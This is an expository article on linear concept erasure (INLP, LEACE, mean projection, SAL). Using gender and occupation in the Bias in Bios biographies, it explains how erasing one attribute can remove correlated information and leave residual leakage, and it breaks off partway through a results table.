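# What linear concept erasure removes besides the erased attribute

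## Erasing an attribute from a representation

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the vectors inside a neural network so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen attribute from them. The attribute is often gender or race, but the methods work for any labeled property, such as part of speech or the presence of a chest tube on an X-ray. The edit is usually a single matrix multiplication. When the attribute is correlated with something the user wants to keep, as gender is with occupation, the edit may remove some of the occupation information too, and it may still leave gender detectable in other ways.

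### Representations, directions and probes

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's *representation* or embedding, and uses that list for all further computation. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is often used in erasure experiments, represents a biography as a vector of 768 numbers. A *reader* is anything that takes such a vector as input, whether a separate classifier or the next layer of the same network.

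A property such as "woman" or "nurse" usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many of the 768 numbers, rather than to any single number. In the standard example from word vectors, recounted in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), "men" minus "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", so the difference behaves like a gender direction. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the more general linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of their internal vectors. An eraser's guarantee against linear classifiers doesn't depend on this hypothesis, but the hope that the guarantee also matters inside a deep network does, because much of the network's computation is nonlinear.

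A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict an attribute from representations. A linear probe has a vector v of weights, one for each coordinate. For a representation x, it computes the score v·x + b, where v·x multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and b is a constant. For example, the probe might predict "woman" if the score is above zero and "man" otherwise. The prediction depends only on the position of x along the direction v. If the probe does better on new examples than always guessing the more common label, the attribute is linearly readable from the representations.

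*Projection* disables such a probe. Scale v to length one; subtracting (v·x)v from x then removes whatever x has along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose representations had only two coordinates, with v = (0.6, 0.8) as the probe's direction and x = (2, 1) as the representation of one biography. Then v·x = 2, the part to subtract is (1.2, 1.6), and the biography ends up at (0.8, −0.6), where v·x is zero. Projection makes v·x zero for every other biography too, so the probe now gives the same answer for all of them. As a matrix, the operation is P = I − vvᵀ. The directions that a projection sends to zero form its *kernel* (here the line through v), and the subspace in which its outputs lie is its *range* (here the line at right angles to v). An oblique projection can have the same kernel but a different range, because it also moves points along v but onto a line that is not at right angles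 to v.

Suppose a second probe in the toy example reads occupation from the first coordinate. The edit changes that coordinate from 2 to 0.8, so the occupation score changes too. Only probes whose directions are at right angles to v keep the same scores. Two biographies that differed only along v become the same point, so no probe, however powerful, can tell them apart.

### Reasons for erasing

Fairness is the best-known reason to erase an attribute. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives hiring and loan approval as decisions that should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. Many classifiers end in a linear layer, and the reasoning is that this layer cannot use gender in its decision if no linear classifier can predict gender from its inputs. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that preventing such prediction does not in general satisfy other definitions of fairness,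 such as equal success rates for both groups, although in their experiments it also improved fairness by such a definition.

Privacy is a more recent motive. Hospitals can share representations of medical images instead of the images themselves. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that wants recipients to detect a collapsed lung from these representations without learning whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes are correlated in the records, as gender and occupation are in biographies.

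Erasure can also test whether a model uses a piece of information, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is present in a representation. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an eraser of the same name, states that a model can use a concept only if its internal vectors carry information about it. So one can remove the information and see whether the model gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this to BERT's word predictions. With the words visible in the input, BERT's accuracy was 94.12%. Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) removed 264 directions and cut accuracy to 61.92%, whereas removing 264 random directions left it at 89.65%. A probe identified where phrases begin with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for a constant guess, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.21%, compared with 94.00% on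 the same data before erasure.

If erasing a property damages a model's performance, we can infer that the model used that property only if the eraser removed nothing else. Elazar and colleagues noted that the removed features might merely correlate with the property. As a check, they gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its final layer. When the erased property was coarse part of speech, accuracy recovered to above its original level. For syntactic dependency labels, which record a word's grammatical role, it recovered to only 73.78%, compared with 94.12% originally, and they concluded that the edit had also removed unrelated features. A full recovery would not have proved that the edit removed only the property, since retraining can make up for other losses too. Removing unrelated features lowers accuracy in a fairness application and can make the conclusion wrong in an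 experiment like this one.

### Gender and occupation in *Bias in Bios*

The running example comes from a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built for *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of gender bias in occupation classifiers. They searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The opening sentence supplies the occupation label, and a classifier has to predict that label from the remaining text. The gender label comes from the pronouns, so it has only two values, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out people who fit neither. Many later experiments use a copy with 393,423 biographies, because some had disappeared from the web by the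 time Ravfogel and colleagues collected them.

Here, gender is the *erased attribute*, Z, and occupation is the *correlated attribute*, W, which one would like to keep. Some occupations are much more strongly associated with gender than others. The table shows the dataset's shares of women, which *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) lists, beside the US government's 2023 workforce figures, which *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) reproduces.

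| Occupation | Women in *Bias in Bios* | Women in the US workforce, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 92.8% | 86.3% |
| Nurse | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| Professor | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Software engineer | 15.8% | 20.2% |
| Surgeon | 14.8% | 20.0% |

The dataset is a little more lopsided than the American workforce in both its most male and its most female occupations. Over the whole dataset, though, the association between occupation and gender is moderate, because professors make up almost a third of it and are split fairly evenly between men and women. The counts published in *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) imply that guessing the majority gender of each person's occupation is right 62.7% of the time, against 53.7% for always guessing "man".

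To measure bias in an occupation classifier, De-Arteaga and colleagues compare its true positive rates (TPR). For gender z and occupation w,

TPR(z, w) = P(the classifier predicts w | the person has gender z and occupation w),

and the *TPR gap* for women in occupation w is TPR(woman, w) − TPR(man, w). Their simplest classifier, which works from the set of words in a biography, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. If a recruiter used it to find surgeons, qualified women would go missing more often than qualified men. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons whom the classifier recognised.

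Across the 28 occupations, the gap rises with the share of women, so the classifier tends to do worse on whichever gender is already the minority, as it does with surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 between the gap and the share of women for three kinds of text representation. Ravfogel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.883 for BERT's representations. They also calculated the root mean square of the gaps over occupations, which was 0.184 for BERT before any erasure.

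A TPR gap describes the decisions of one occupation classifier, while a probe's accuracy tests what the representation contains. A small gap therefore does not prove that gender has been removed. In occupations with little or no gap, for example, one of the classifiers that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained still gave weight to the word "women".

### Correlated in the data, separable in the world

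Gender and occupation are correlated in these biographies, but neither determines the other. There are male nurses and female surgeons, and changing occupation does not change a person's gender. Work on linear representations calls concepts that can vary freely in this way causally separable. The correlation reflects who holds which job in a particular collection of web pages, and it could be weaker or reversed in a different collection without any change in what "woman" or "surgeon" means.

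One can imitate the separation by editing the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from biographies, swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", and left everything else as it was. An ideal occupation classifier would make the same predictions after these edits, but between 4.6% and 12.2% of their classifiers' predictions changed, depending on the representation. They point out that the edited text does not show how the biography would read if its subject had been of the other gender, because much else in a life story correlates with gender.

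Deleting the gendered words does not solve the problem either. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and titles from a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. Classifiers still identified gender with 65.5% accuracy from the words alone and 68.2% with a recurrent neural network. Because the sample was balanced, chance was 50% and occupation could not help. "Husband" and "mother" were among the most predictive remaining words. So many words correlate with gender to some degree that the researchers judged it infeasible to delete them all, which is a major reason to edit the vector instead.

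An eraser gets only vectors and their gender labels. In the counts from Eshuijs and colleagues, 17,236 of the nurses are women and 1,735 are men, so the average vector for women's biographies differs from the average for men's partly because a larger share of the women are nurses. The gender labels don't identify that part of the difference as occupational.

Erasing gender from such representations can fail in two ways. *Collateral removal* is the loss of information about occupation along with gender. *Residual leakage* is the information about gender that some reader can still recover afterwards. It may consist of *conditional leakage*, where gender remains readable among people of the same occupation, such as nurses. He and colleagues argue that both failures can occur in the same edit. The edit may damage the information about occupation without hiding what that information reveals about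 gender, and also leave gender readable within each occupation. They also distinguish leakage from the guess about gender that occupation alone permits. A representation that contained only a person's occupation would still support the 62.7% guess, so a successful prediction of gender does not always mean that the representation still contains information about gender separate from occupation.

Erasure methods fall into three families. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a linear probe for the attribute, projects the representations so that the probe fails, and repeats both steps until no new probe does better than guessing. Adversarial removal trains a probe to find the attribute while training an encoder or a projection to make that probe fail. LEACE calculates the smallest change to the representations that prevents any linear classifier from predicting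 the label, using averages and covariances over the labelled data instead of training a probe.

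## What linear guardedness promises and which direction it removes

LEACE gives a representation a property called *linear guardedness*. A representation X linearly guards a label Z if no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. A loss is a penalty that depends on the predictor's score and the true label. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never more than the average of their penalties. Logistic regression, support vector machines and least-squares regression all minimise convex losses, so the definition covers nearly every standard way of training a linear probe.

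An earlier definition, in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), uses only log loss. It compares the lowest log loss that a family of predictors can reach with and without the representation. The difference, V-information, is a version of mutual information restricted to that family. Ordinary mutual information would be too strict here because it also counts anything a nonlinear predictor could find.

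### Why equal averages defeat every linear predictor

The *LEACE* paper proves that five statements about X and Z are equivalent:

1. X linearly guards Z, meaning that no other vector would leave linear predictors with a higher minimum loss.
2. Under every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant.
3. All label groups have the same mean vector.
4. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with the label.
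5. Every linear score has the same average in every label group.

The third statement is the easiest to check, and a short argument shows why it implies the second. Suppose the average vector for women's biographies equals the average for men's, and write μ for both. Let s(x) = a·x + b be any linear score and L any convex loss. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. For the women alone, this gives

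E[L(s(X), woman) | woman] ≥ L(E[s(X) | woman], woman) = L(a·μ + b, woman).

The equality on the right holds because the average of a linear score is the score of the average vector. The same inequality holds for the men, with the same number a·μ + b. A predictor that always outputs a·μ + b therefore has a loss no higher than that of s in either group. Since a and b were arbitrary, no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

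Conversely, suppose the two averages differ in some coordinate. That coordinate is then correlated with the label, so a least-squares regression of the label on that coordinate alone reduces the squared error of the best constant predictor by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. Squared error is a convex loss, so X does not guard Z.

The guarantee does not strictly cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. If two groups have the same mean but differently shaped distributions, more of one group than of the other may lie above some threshold, and a classifier with that threshold can beat the majority guess. He et al. make a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. They add that a probe trained to the optimum under a strictly convex loss returns a constant score, so its AUROC is exactly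 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. Standard training will not find such a threshold even when one exists, as it does in the worked example below.

### The kernel must contain the cross-covariance

Most linear erasers have the form r(x) = Px + b, with a matrix P and a constant vector b. Covariance ignores constants and passes through linear maps, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Cov(X, Z).

By the fourth statement, the erased representation guards Z exactly when P sends the *cross-covariance* Cov(X, Z) to zero, or in other words when the kernel of P contains it. For a label with two values, 1 for women and 0 for men, the cross-covariance is a single vector,

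Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p) δ, with δ = E[X | woman] − E[X | man],

where p is the share of women. Erasing gender therefore requires removing one direction, the difference between the two average vectors. EleutherAI, the research group that developed LEACE, describes neutralising this direction as both necessary and sufficient for erasing a binary concept linearly. A label with k values can require up to k − 1 directions.

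The requirement does not depend on the length of δ, so the eraser must remove the direction completely even when the difference in means is tiny.

The condition fixes the smallest possible kernel but leaves the range open. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that the choice of range doesn't change the predictions of a linear model retrained after the projection, if the model is trained without regularisation and with a loss that has a unique minimum. Suppose P and P′ are projections with the same kernel. The difference between x and Px lies in that kernel, so P′x = P′(Px). The output of each projection can therefore be calculated from the output of the other. For such a model, the kernel alone determines how much occupation information the eraser destroys.

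Holstege and colleagues name two situations in which the range does matter. The first is training with regularisation, which penalises large weights, because two projections may require weights of different sizes for the same prediction. The second is passing the erased vectors to a frozen component, such as the remaining layers of a language model. Its weights cannot be adjusted, so it works better if the erased vectors stay close to the originals.

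### Deriving LEACE

LEACE chooses the range that makes the edit smallest. Among all maps Px + b that make the cross-covariance zero, it selects the one that minimizes the expected squared distance between the original and edited vectors. The solution takes four steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the overall mean μ from every vector.
2. Whiten them by multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. The gender direction δ becomes u = Σ^(−1/2)δ.
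3. Project at right angles to u, as in the toy projection of the previous section.
4. Unwhiten by multiplying by Σ^(1/2), and add μ back.

As one formula,

LEACE(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened cross-covariance. If some coordinates are redundant and Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.

To see why these steps give the smallest edit, let y be the whitened version of x. Coordinate i of the centred x is a weighted sum of the coordinates of y, rᵢ·y, where rᵢ is a vector of weights. The eraser replaces rᵢ with new weights aᵢ. Because the coordinates of y are uncorrelated with variance one, the expected squared change in coordinate i is the squared distance between aᵢ and rᵢ. Guardedness requires aᵢ·u = 0. The closest vector to rᵢ that meets this requirement is rᵢ minus its component along u, which is what the orthogonal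 projection in step 3 produces. This projection minimises the change in every coordinate separately, so weighting some coordinates more heavily in the total distance would not change the answer.

For a binary label the formula simplifies to

LEACE(x) = x − t(x) δ, with t(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Up to scale and a constant, t(x) is the least-squares prediction of gender from x, so LEACE in effect moves each biography's representation along δ by an amount proportional to that prediction.

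The means and covariances are estimated from a sample, so the group means become exactly equal in that sample but only approximately equal elsewhere. For a gender difference that is large relative to the sampling error, He and colleagues estimate that the squared length of the difference remaining in the wider population, in whitened coordinates, is about (d − 1)/(n p(1 − p)), where d is the number of coordinates, n the number of examples and p the proportion of women. With BERT's 768 coordinates and equal numbers of women and men, this is about 0.012 for a sample of 250,000 biographies but 1.5 for a sample of 2,000. Each whitened coordinate has variance one, so the difference left with the smaller sample is large enough for a probe to detect.

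### Mean projection and SAL

Two simpler erasers remove the same direction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, propose *mean projection*, which uses the orthogonal projection along δ without any whitening:

MP(x) = x − (δᵀx / δᵀδ) δ.

Mean projection and LEACE both move a point along δ and differ only in how far. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that they coincide when the data have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates with variance one, since whitening then does nothing. The paper studies steering, which changes a generative model's behaviour by editing its internal vectors while it runs. A common way to suppress a concept by steering is to project out its mean difference, which is equivalent to LEACE when the data meet those conditions.

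Spectral attribute removal, or *SAL*, starts from the cross-covariance matrix. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, apply a singular value decomposition, which finds pairs of directions, one in the representation and one in the label, in decreasing order of how strongly they co-vary. If U₁ holds the first k of the directions in the representation, then

SAL(x) = x − U₁U₁ᵀx.

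For a binary label and centred data, the matrix has only one such direction, δ scaled to length one, so SAL is the same as mean projection. Shao and colleagues nevertheless had to remove two directions from a set of gendered word vectors. A linear classifier still identified gender perfectly after they removed the first, and its accuracy fell to 50.2% after they removed the second. Their derivation assumes centred data. Without centring, a label with one column per gender gives a matrix with two independent columns, one for each group's mean, which may explain why they had to remove a second direction.

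Haghighatkhah and colleagues define guarding by accuracy, so that a linear classifier should not significantly outperform a majority guess. Mean projection can fail under this definition, because a few outliers may pull a group's mean far from most of its members. They therefore also propose removing the difference between the groups' Tukey medians, a kind of multidimensional median. After this projection, any linear classifier must misclassify at least a certain number of points. In d dimensions, however, that minimum may be as small as one in d + 1 members of the smaller group, and Tukey medians take a lot of computation when d is large. Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend mean projection for practical use.

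### How occupation enters the gender direction

LEACE, mean projection and SAL all remove the difference between the average woman's and the average man's biography, part of which comes from occupation. The law of total covariance shows how much. For any third variable W,

Cov(X, Z) = E[Cov(X, Z | W)] + Cov(E[X | W], E[Z | W]).

Let W be 1 for nurses and 0 for people in one other job. Write q for the share of nurses, c₁ and c₀ for the covariance of X with gender within each occupation, μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean vectors of the two occupations, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ for their shares of women. The first term averages the covariances within occupations. In the second, both the mean vector and the share of women change only with W, whose variance is q(1 − q). He and colleagues thus obtain

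Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

The vectors c₀ and c₁ describe how women's biographies differ from men's in the same job, which is what most people would want a gender eraser to remove. The last term points from the average biography in the other job to the average nurse's biography. It is zero only if both jobs have the same share of women, in which case occupation and gender are uncorrelated, or if both jobs have the same mean vector, in which case occupation was not linearly readable before erasure.

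With more than two occupations, the last term becomes a sum over occupations. Each occupation contributes the difference between its mean vector and the overall mean, multiplied by its share of the dataset and by how far its share of women is from the average. In *Bias in Bios*, nurses make up about 5% of the biographies and are 91% women, compared with 46% in the whole dataset. Professors are about six times as numerous, but their share of women is only about one percentage point below the average, so the nurses' mean vector has roughly six times the weight of the professors' in the gender direction. About 9% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses, so the difference between the average woman's and the average man's biography includes nearly a tenth of the difference between nurses and everyone else.

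### An example with two axes

Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first, w, is +1 for nurses and −1 for people in the other job. The second, z, is +1 for women and −1 for men. Half of the people are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, so the correlation between w and z is 0.6.

The average woman has w = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and z = 1, while the average man is at (−0.6, −1). The difference between them points along (0.6, 1), so an eraser must remove that direction rather than just the second coordinate, even though each attribute has its own axis at right angles to the other.

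With gender labels of 1 and 0, the full cross-covariance is (0.3, 0.5), which is the sum of two parts. The part from within occupations is (0, 0.32), which has only a gender component. The part from differences between occupations is (0.3, 0.18), which supplies all of the occupation component. It also has a gender component because nurses, who average (1, 0.6), are more likely to be women.

A linear reader of the erased representation can use only scores that are zero at (0.6, 1). In two dimensions, these are all multiples of w − 0.6z.

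| Group | Share of everyone | Original w | Surviving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurses | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Women in the other job | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Men in the other job | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

The average score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0 for women and 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0 for men, as guardedness requires. Nurses still have positive scores and everyone else has negative ones, so the score still identifies occupation perfectly if there is no noise. Among nurses, it also separates women from men. But the two largest groups, female nurses and men in the other job, were 2 apart on the occupation axis and are now only 0.8 apart.

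Real representations are noisy, so suppose each coordinate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.5. Before erasure, a classifier that uses only the occupation axis is correct with probability Φ(1/0.5) = 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best linear combination of both axes reaches 98.2%. After erasure, the noise in w − 0.6z has standard deviation 0.5 × √(1 + 0.36) = 0.583. The classifier correctly classifies female nurses with probability Φ(0.4/0.583) = 75.4% and male nurses with probability Φ(1.6/0.583) = 99.7%. The accuracies for the other job are the same with the genders swapped, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 75.4% + 0.2 × 99.7% = 80.2%.

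The classifier's accuracy falls only for people who fit the pattern, female nurses and men in the other job, from 97.7% to 75.4%. It rises slightly for male nurses and women in the other job. A more powerful classifier would not help, because only one coordinate remains and nurses are more common than others at every positive value of it, so a threshold at zero is the best possible rule.

The same threshold shows why guardedness does not guarantee anything about accuracy. Guessing "woman" whenever the score is above zero is right for 60.4% of people, even though logistic regression on the score would predict the same probability for everyone.

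Projections with different ranges move the points to different places but leave the score w − 0.6z unchanged. LEACE moves the noiseless female nurse from (1, 1) to about (0.36, −0.06), and mean projection moves her to (0.29, −0.18), but her score is 0.4 in both places. Over the whole noisy population, LEACE moves points by a mean squared distance of 1.67, compared with 1.78 for mean projection. Another possible projection leaves the occupation axis untouched. It would keep (1, 0) in place but still move the female nurse to (0.4, 0), because removing (0.6, 1) moves anyone whose gender coordinate is nonzero.

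About 15 points of this loss come from equalising the averages, and another three come from losing a dimension. EleutherAI describes a variant of LEACE that uses each example's own label when editing it. In the example, it subtracts (0.6, 1) from every woman's representation and adds the same vector to every man's, so both dimensions remain and their noise is unchanged. The four groups have the same positions on the occupation axis as in the table, at 0.4, 1.6, −1.6 and −0.4. With noise of 0.5, occupation accuracy is 83.0%.

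### Changing the correlation and the strength of the gender signal

For a general correlation r, erasure removes the direction (r, 1) and leaves the score w − rz. People who fit the pattern have scores 1 − r away from zero, and the rest have scores 1 + r away. Keeping the noise at 0.5 gives the following accuracies after erasure.

| Correlation | Women who are nurses | Accuracy, people who fit the pattern | Accuracy, everyone else | Overall |
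|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 91.0% | 99.4% | 93.9% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 75.4% | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 55.9% | 99.8% | 58.1% |

At correlation 0, the eraser removes only the gender axis and leaves occupation intact. As the correlation approaches 1, the people who fit the pattern cluster around zero and become almost the entire population. At exactly 1, every nurse is a woman and every woman is a nurse, so the two attributes have identical labels and erasing one also erases the other.

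Erasing gender reduces occupation accuracy more when the separate gender signal is weaker, and most when there is none. Suppose the representation records gender only faintly, at +0.2 and −0.2, while the correlation stays at 0.6. The difference in means is now proportional to (0.6, 0.2), which lies mostly along occupation. A reader must multiply the faint gender coordinate by three, along with its noise, to cancel the average difference, and occupation accuracy drops to 65%. If the representation records gender only through occupation, c₀ and c₁ are zero, and the removed direction is the occupation axis itself because nothing else predicts the gender label. Accuracy then falls to 50%.

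Erasing one attribute can damage another even if the two are independent in the world, because a network may store them along overlapping directions. In that case, c₀ and c₁ themselves point partly along occupation. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, analyse this case for two features whose directions have cosine ρ. Removing one orthogonally leaves the other with a fraction 1 − ρ² of its squared length. An oblique map can preserve the second direction exactly, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as the directions converge. When they lie on the same line, no linear map can remove one and keep the other. Samanta and colleagues tested this last case in a small network trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs. LEACE reduced detection of the target feature to chance, while the mean squared error for the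 other feature rose from 0.020 to 0.044.

### Why spare dimensions soften the loss

Erasing a binary label removes only one of BERT's 768 dimensions. A biography also gives evidence of its subject's occupation in many places, such as the employer, the degree and the choice of verbs, so a classifier that loses one direction can combine evidence from the others.

The two-axis example shows what this achieves if the representation holds several copies of both coordinates, each with independent noise of 0.5. A linear reader can average the copies, which reduces the noise without changing the signal. With one copy, occupation accuracy after erasure is 80%, as before. It rises to 93% with four copies and 98% with nine.

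Female nurses stay at 0.4 and male nurses at 1.6, however many copies there are. This follows from a general result of He and colleagues. If a linear score separates the two occupations by the same amount d among women and among men, then under guardedness the average scores of women and men in the same job must differ by βd, where β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. Here β is 0.6 and d is 2, so the difference is 1.2. Extra dimensions cannot remove this shift, but they can make the noise small enough for a classifier to work despite it.

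Having many occupations also helps preserve occupation information. The mean vectors of 28 occupations can span up to 27 dimensions, and removing one direction reduces that number by at most one. A contrast between two occupations with similar shares of women may barely overlap with the gender direction, so erasure would leave it almost unchanged. These factors explain how LEACE can remove far less occupation information from real biographies than it does in two dimensions, though how much less depends on how redundantly a particular model encodes occupation.

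Linear erasure can also remove every dimension. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case where the label is itself a vector, an expert embedding with as many coordinates as the representation. In this case the cross-covariance is an invertible square matrix, so its columns span the entire space, and the only linear map that sends them all to zero is the zero map. LEACE therefore erases the whole representation, including two features that have only a small covariance with the expert embedding.

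## Iterative nullspace projection and what each round takes away

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds the directions to remove by training probes instead of comparing group averages. When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in 2020, existing methods either removed a hand-picked direction, such as "he" minus "she", or trained a network against an adversary, which is hard and often leaves the attribute readable. INLP became popular and is still in use. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) counts 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning LEACE or mean projection.

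### The algorithm

For a binary label such as gender, INLP works as follows.

1. Train a linear probe, with weight vector v, to predict gender from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the probe's nullspace, which is the set of vectors with v·x = 0.
3. Train a new probe on the projected representations, and project again.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the more common label, or until a set number of rounds is over.

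The product of all these projections is a single matrix, which can then edit new representations without knowing their gender labels.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each probe's weights are orthogonal to those of all earlier probes if training starts from zero and minimises a convex loss by gradient descent. Each training step adds a multiple of some example to the weights, and after a projection every example lies in the nullspace of the earlier probes, so the new weights lie there too. The m rounds therefore remove m separate directions. If the label has k values, the probe has a weight vector for each value, and one round can remove up to k directions.

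Users differ on when to stop. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors and up to 300 on biographies. *IndicFairFace* (2026), which applies the method to a vision-language model to reduce geographical bias, continues until the probe's accuracy is about 0.5. *GGSS* (2026) uses INLP as a baseline for removing race from image representations and allows at most ten rounds.

### Why one round is rarely enough

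To prevent linear probes from predicting gender, an eraser must remove δ, the difference between the two group averages. The weights of a trained probe usually point in another direction. For a least-squares probe, they are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, because the probe gives less weight to directions that are noisy or repeat information in other directions. Σ⁻¹δ is parallel to δ if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, but real representations don't meet these conditions.

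Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines for most of their experiments. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that the weights of a support vector machine depend mainly on the examples near the border between the two groups, and that the many examples further inside have no influence. Removing the direction defined by these weights guarantees only that no linear classifier can still separate the groups perfectly, and the best one may make just a single error.

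In the two-axis example from the previous section, the coordinates are w for occupation and z for gender, with a correlation of 0.6 and noise of 0.5, and δ points along (0.6, 1). A least-squares probe for gender has weights proportional to (0.15, 0.89), so the first round removes a direction close to the gender axis. The remaining coordinate is approximately 0.99w − 0.17z. Erasure reduces the accuracy of classifying occupation only slightly, from 98.2% to 95.7% using this coordinate.

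But gender can still be predicted from the remaining coordinate. Women average 0.85 higher than men on it, and guessing "woman" whenever it is positive is right 76% of the time. This coordinate is nearly the occupation axis, and it predicts gender only because most of the women are nurses. The second probe can use only this coordinate, so the second round removes it and occupation accuracy falls to 50%. LEACE, which removes only δ, leaves occupation accuracy at 80.2%.

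A representation with 768 coordinates isn't empty after the second round, but the process is similar. Early probes can rely on strong signals such as pronouns. Once those are gone, the best remaining predictors of gender are its correlates, including occupation. Even the first probe may use some of these. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) notes that logistic regression on correlated data can pick up main-task features. In later rounds, when the group averages are almost equal, a probe mostly fits sampling noise, and its directions are close to random.

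### Race and sentiment in tweets

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the effect of correlation by varying how strongly race, the attribute they erased, was correlated with sentiment in a set of tweets. Race was labeled by whether a tweet was in African American or Standard American English, and sentiment, happy or sad, by emojis. Each race and each sentiment always had 50,000 tweets, and only the pairing changed. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. They trained a small network to predict sentiment from the output of DeepMoji, a model that predicts emojis, then applied INLP to the network's hidden layer and retrained its final layer.

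| Ratio | Sentiment accuracy, before → after INLP | Change | TPR gap, before → after INLP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 → 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.19 → 0.16 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 → 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.29 → 0.22 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 → 0.66 | −0.15 | 0.38 → 0.24 | −0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 → 0.67 | −0.17 | 0.45 → 0.15 | −0.30 |

Accuracy before erasure rises with the ratio because race becomes a better predictor of sentiment, and a good eraser should remove that advantage. A network with no information about race would presumably score about 0.76 at every ratio, which is the accuracy before erasure at 0.5, where race doesn't help predict sentiment. By that standard, about 8 of the 17 points lost at a ratio of 0.8 come from removing race as a predictor, and the other 9 come from losing information about sentiment itself. At 0.7, about 10 of the 15 points come from losing information about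 sentiment.

At a ratio of 0.5, INLP lowered performance by only one point, so the number of removed dimensions cannot explain the larger losses unless INLP ran for many more rounds at the higher ratios. The correlation between race and sentiment is the more likely cause, though perhaps not only through the difference in averages. Each round's probe was trained on tweets of only one sentiment, which should keep the between-class term in He and colleagues' formula out of its weights. However, the hidden layer had been trained on the correlated tweets. At a ratio of 0.8, the network could predict sentiment better by using race as evidence for it, so it may have stored the two along overlapping directions. Removing one would then damage the other.

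Ravfogel and colleagues call their number of rounds somewhat arbitrary and suggest adjusting it to balance accuracy against fairness. At a ratio of 0.8, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the TPR gap with little loss of accuracy, and further rounds reduced both the gap and accuracy more sharply. However, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a case in which stopping early left a classifier relying more on the unwanted attribute than before erasure.

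### Gender and occupation in biographies

For the *Bias in Bios* data, Ravfogel and colleagues used 100 probes on bag-of-words vectors (counts of the words in a biography), 150 on sums of FastText word vectors, and 300 on BERT representations. They then retrained the occupation classifier. Two years later, Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same numbers of probes and also tried mean projection.

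| Representation | INLP rounds | Occupation accuracy, 2020 | 2022 rerun | Mean projection, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 77.6% → 77.1% | 76.7% |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 77.9% → 73.6% | 75.6% |
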